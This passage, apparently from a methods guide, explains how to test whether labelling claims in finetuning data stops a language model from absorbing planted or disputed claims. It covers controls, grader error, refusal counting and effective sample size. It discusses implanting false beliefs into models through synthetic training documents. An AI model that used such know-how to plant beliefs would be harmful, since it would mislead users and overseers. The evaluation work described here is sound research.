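The unrelated facts should include some the model learned in earlier training, such as that the heart pumps blood, and some that the developer planted in the same way as the disputed claims but labelled as established. If the model doubts the planted facts, it may have learned to distrust anything that came with a label.

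For the last control, the developer trains the model further on text that doesn't mention the drug, then asks the four questions again, because caution that disappears in the next round of training is of little use. The copy without labels should get the same further training, which may also weaken that copy's memory of the claim.

### Graders

Models usually grade the answers in these tests, and their mistakes can matter for attributed claims. Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet decide whether each answer better fitted the false or the true version of a claim, and left out ambiguous answers. Leaving those out is reasonable for cake temperatures, but it could remove the best answers about a dispute. Suppose that, of 200 answers about the drug, 20 endorse the maker's claim, 20 reject it and 160 say that the maker and the regulator disagree. Excluding those 160 as ambiguous would raise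 the endorsement rate from 10% to 50%.

The grader needs separate categories for answers that endorse a claim, reject it, report that it is disputed, or express ignorance of it. The developer should also count refusals. When Slocum and colleagues asked open-ended questions about events after the knowledge cutoff, the original model declined to answer about half the time and the finetuned models about a fifth of the time. Comparing only the remaining answers would cover about half the questions for the original model and about four fifths for the finetuned models.

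Even a good grader can distort a low rate. If it recognises 95% of endorsements but also wrongly counts 5% of the other answers, a model that never endorses the claim will appear to do so 5% of the time. One that endorses it in 10% of answers will score 14%, because

$$0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.14$$

To estimate these error rates, people have to grade a sample without seeing the model's grades. They should check each category separately. Nguyen and Salim agreed with their grader on 82.5% of 200 pieces of reasoning, but kappa ranged from 1.00 for answers with no reasoning to 0.60 for those that analysed the logic of the sentence. In the drug example, they should check most carefully whether the grader distinguishes "The drug halved deaths, according to the maker" from "The drug halved deaths, as the maker showed".

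### How many questions to ask

Suppose a model trained with labels endorses disputed claims in 10% of 200 independent answers. The formula used for an audit sample gives a 95% margin of about 4 percentage points either way, so the true rate is probably between 6% and 14%. If the copy trained without labels endorses disputed claims in 20% of its own 200 answers, the difference is 10 points, with a margin of about 7 points either way. This suggests that the labels helped.

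The answers to 200 questions about one drug aren't independent, because a model that has learned that the drug works will probably state this in most of them. More questions about the drug would measure more precisely how the model treats that claim, but they wouldn't show how it treats other disputed claims.

A common correction estimates how many independent answers the test is worth:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

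Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number about each claim, and ρ is how strongly answers about the same claim tend to agree, from 0 (no more than answers about different claims) to 1 (always). The table shows how this changes the margin when the endorsement rate is 10% and ρ is 0.5:

| Test | Total answers | Effective number | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 claims, one question each | 200 | 200 | ±4 points |
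| 50 claims, four questions each | 200 | 80 | ±7 points |
| 20 claims, ten questions each | 200 | 36 | ±10 points |

For the same number of answers, testing more claims is better than asking more questions about each one. The four-question test should count as four separate measurements, each with its own rate, so 200 claims need 800 answers. Some claims are easier to believe than others, so it also helps to test every copy of the model on the same claims and compare the copies claim by claim.

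These margins don't cover differences between training runs. Two copies trained on the same labelled documents in a different order may give different answers, and asking each copy more questions won't show how much a third would vary. To find out whether a labelling method works, and not only whether one model turned out well, a developer has to train several models with labels and several without.
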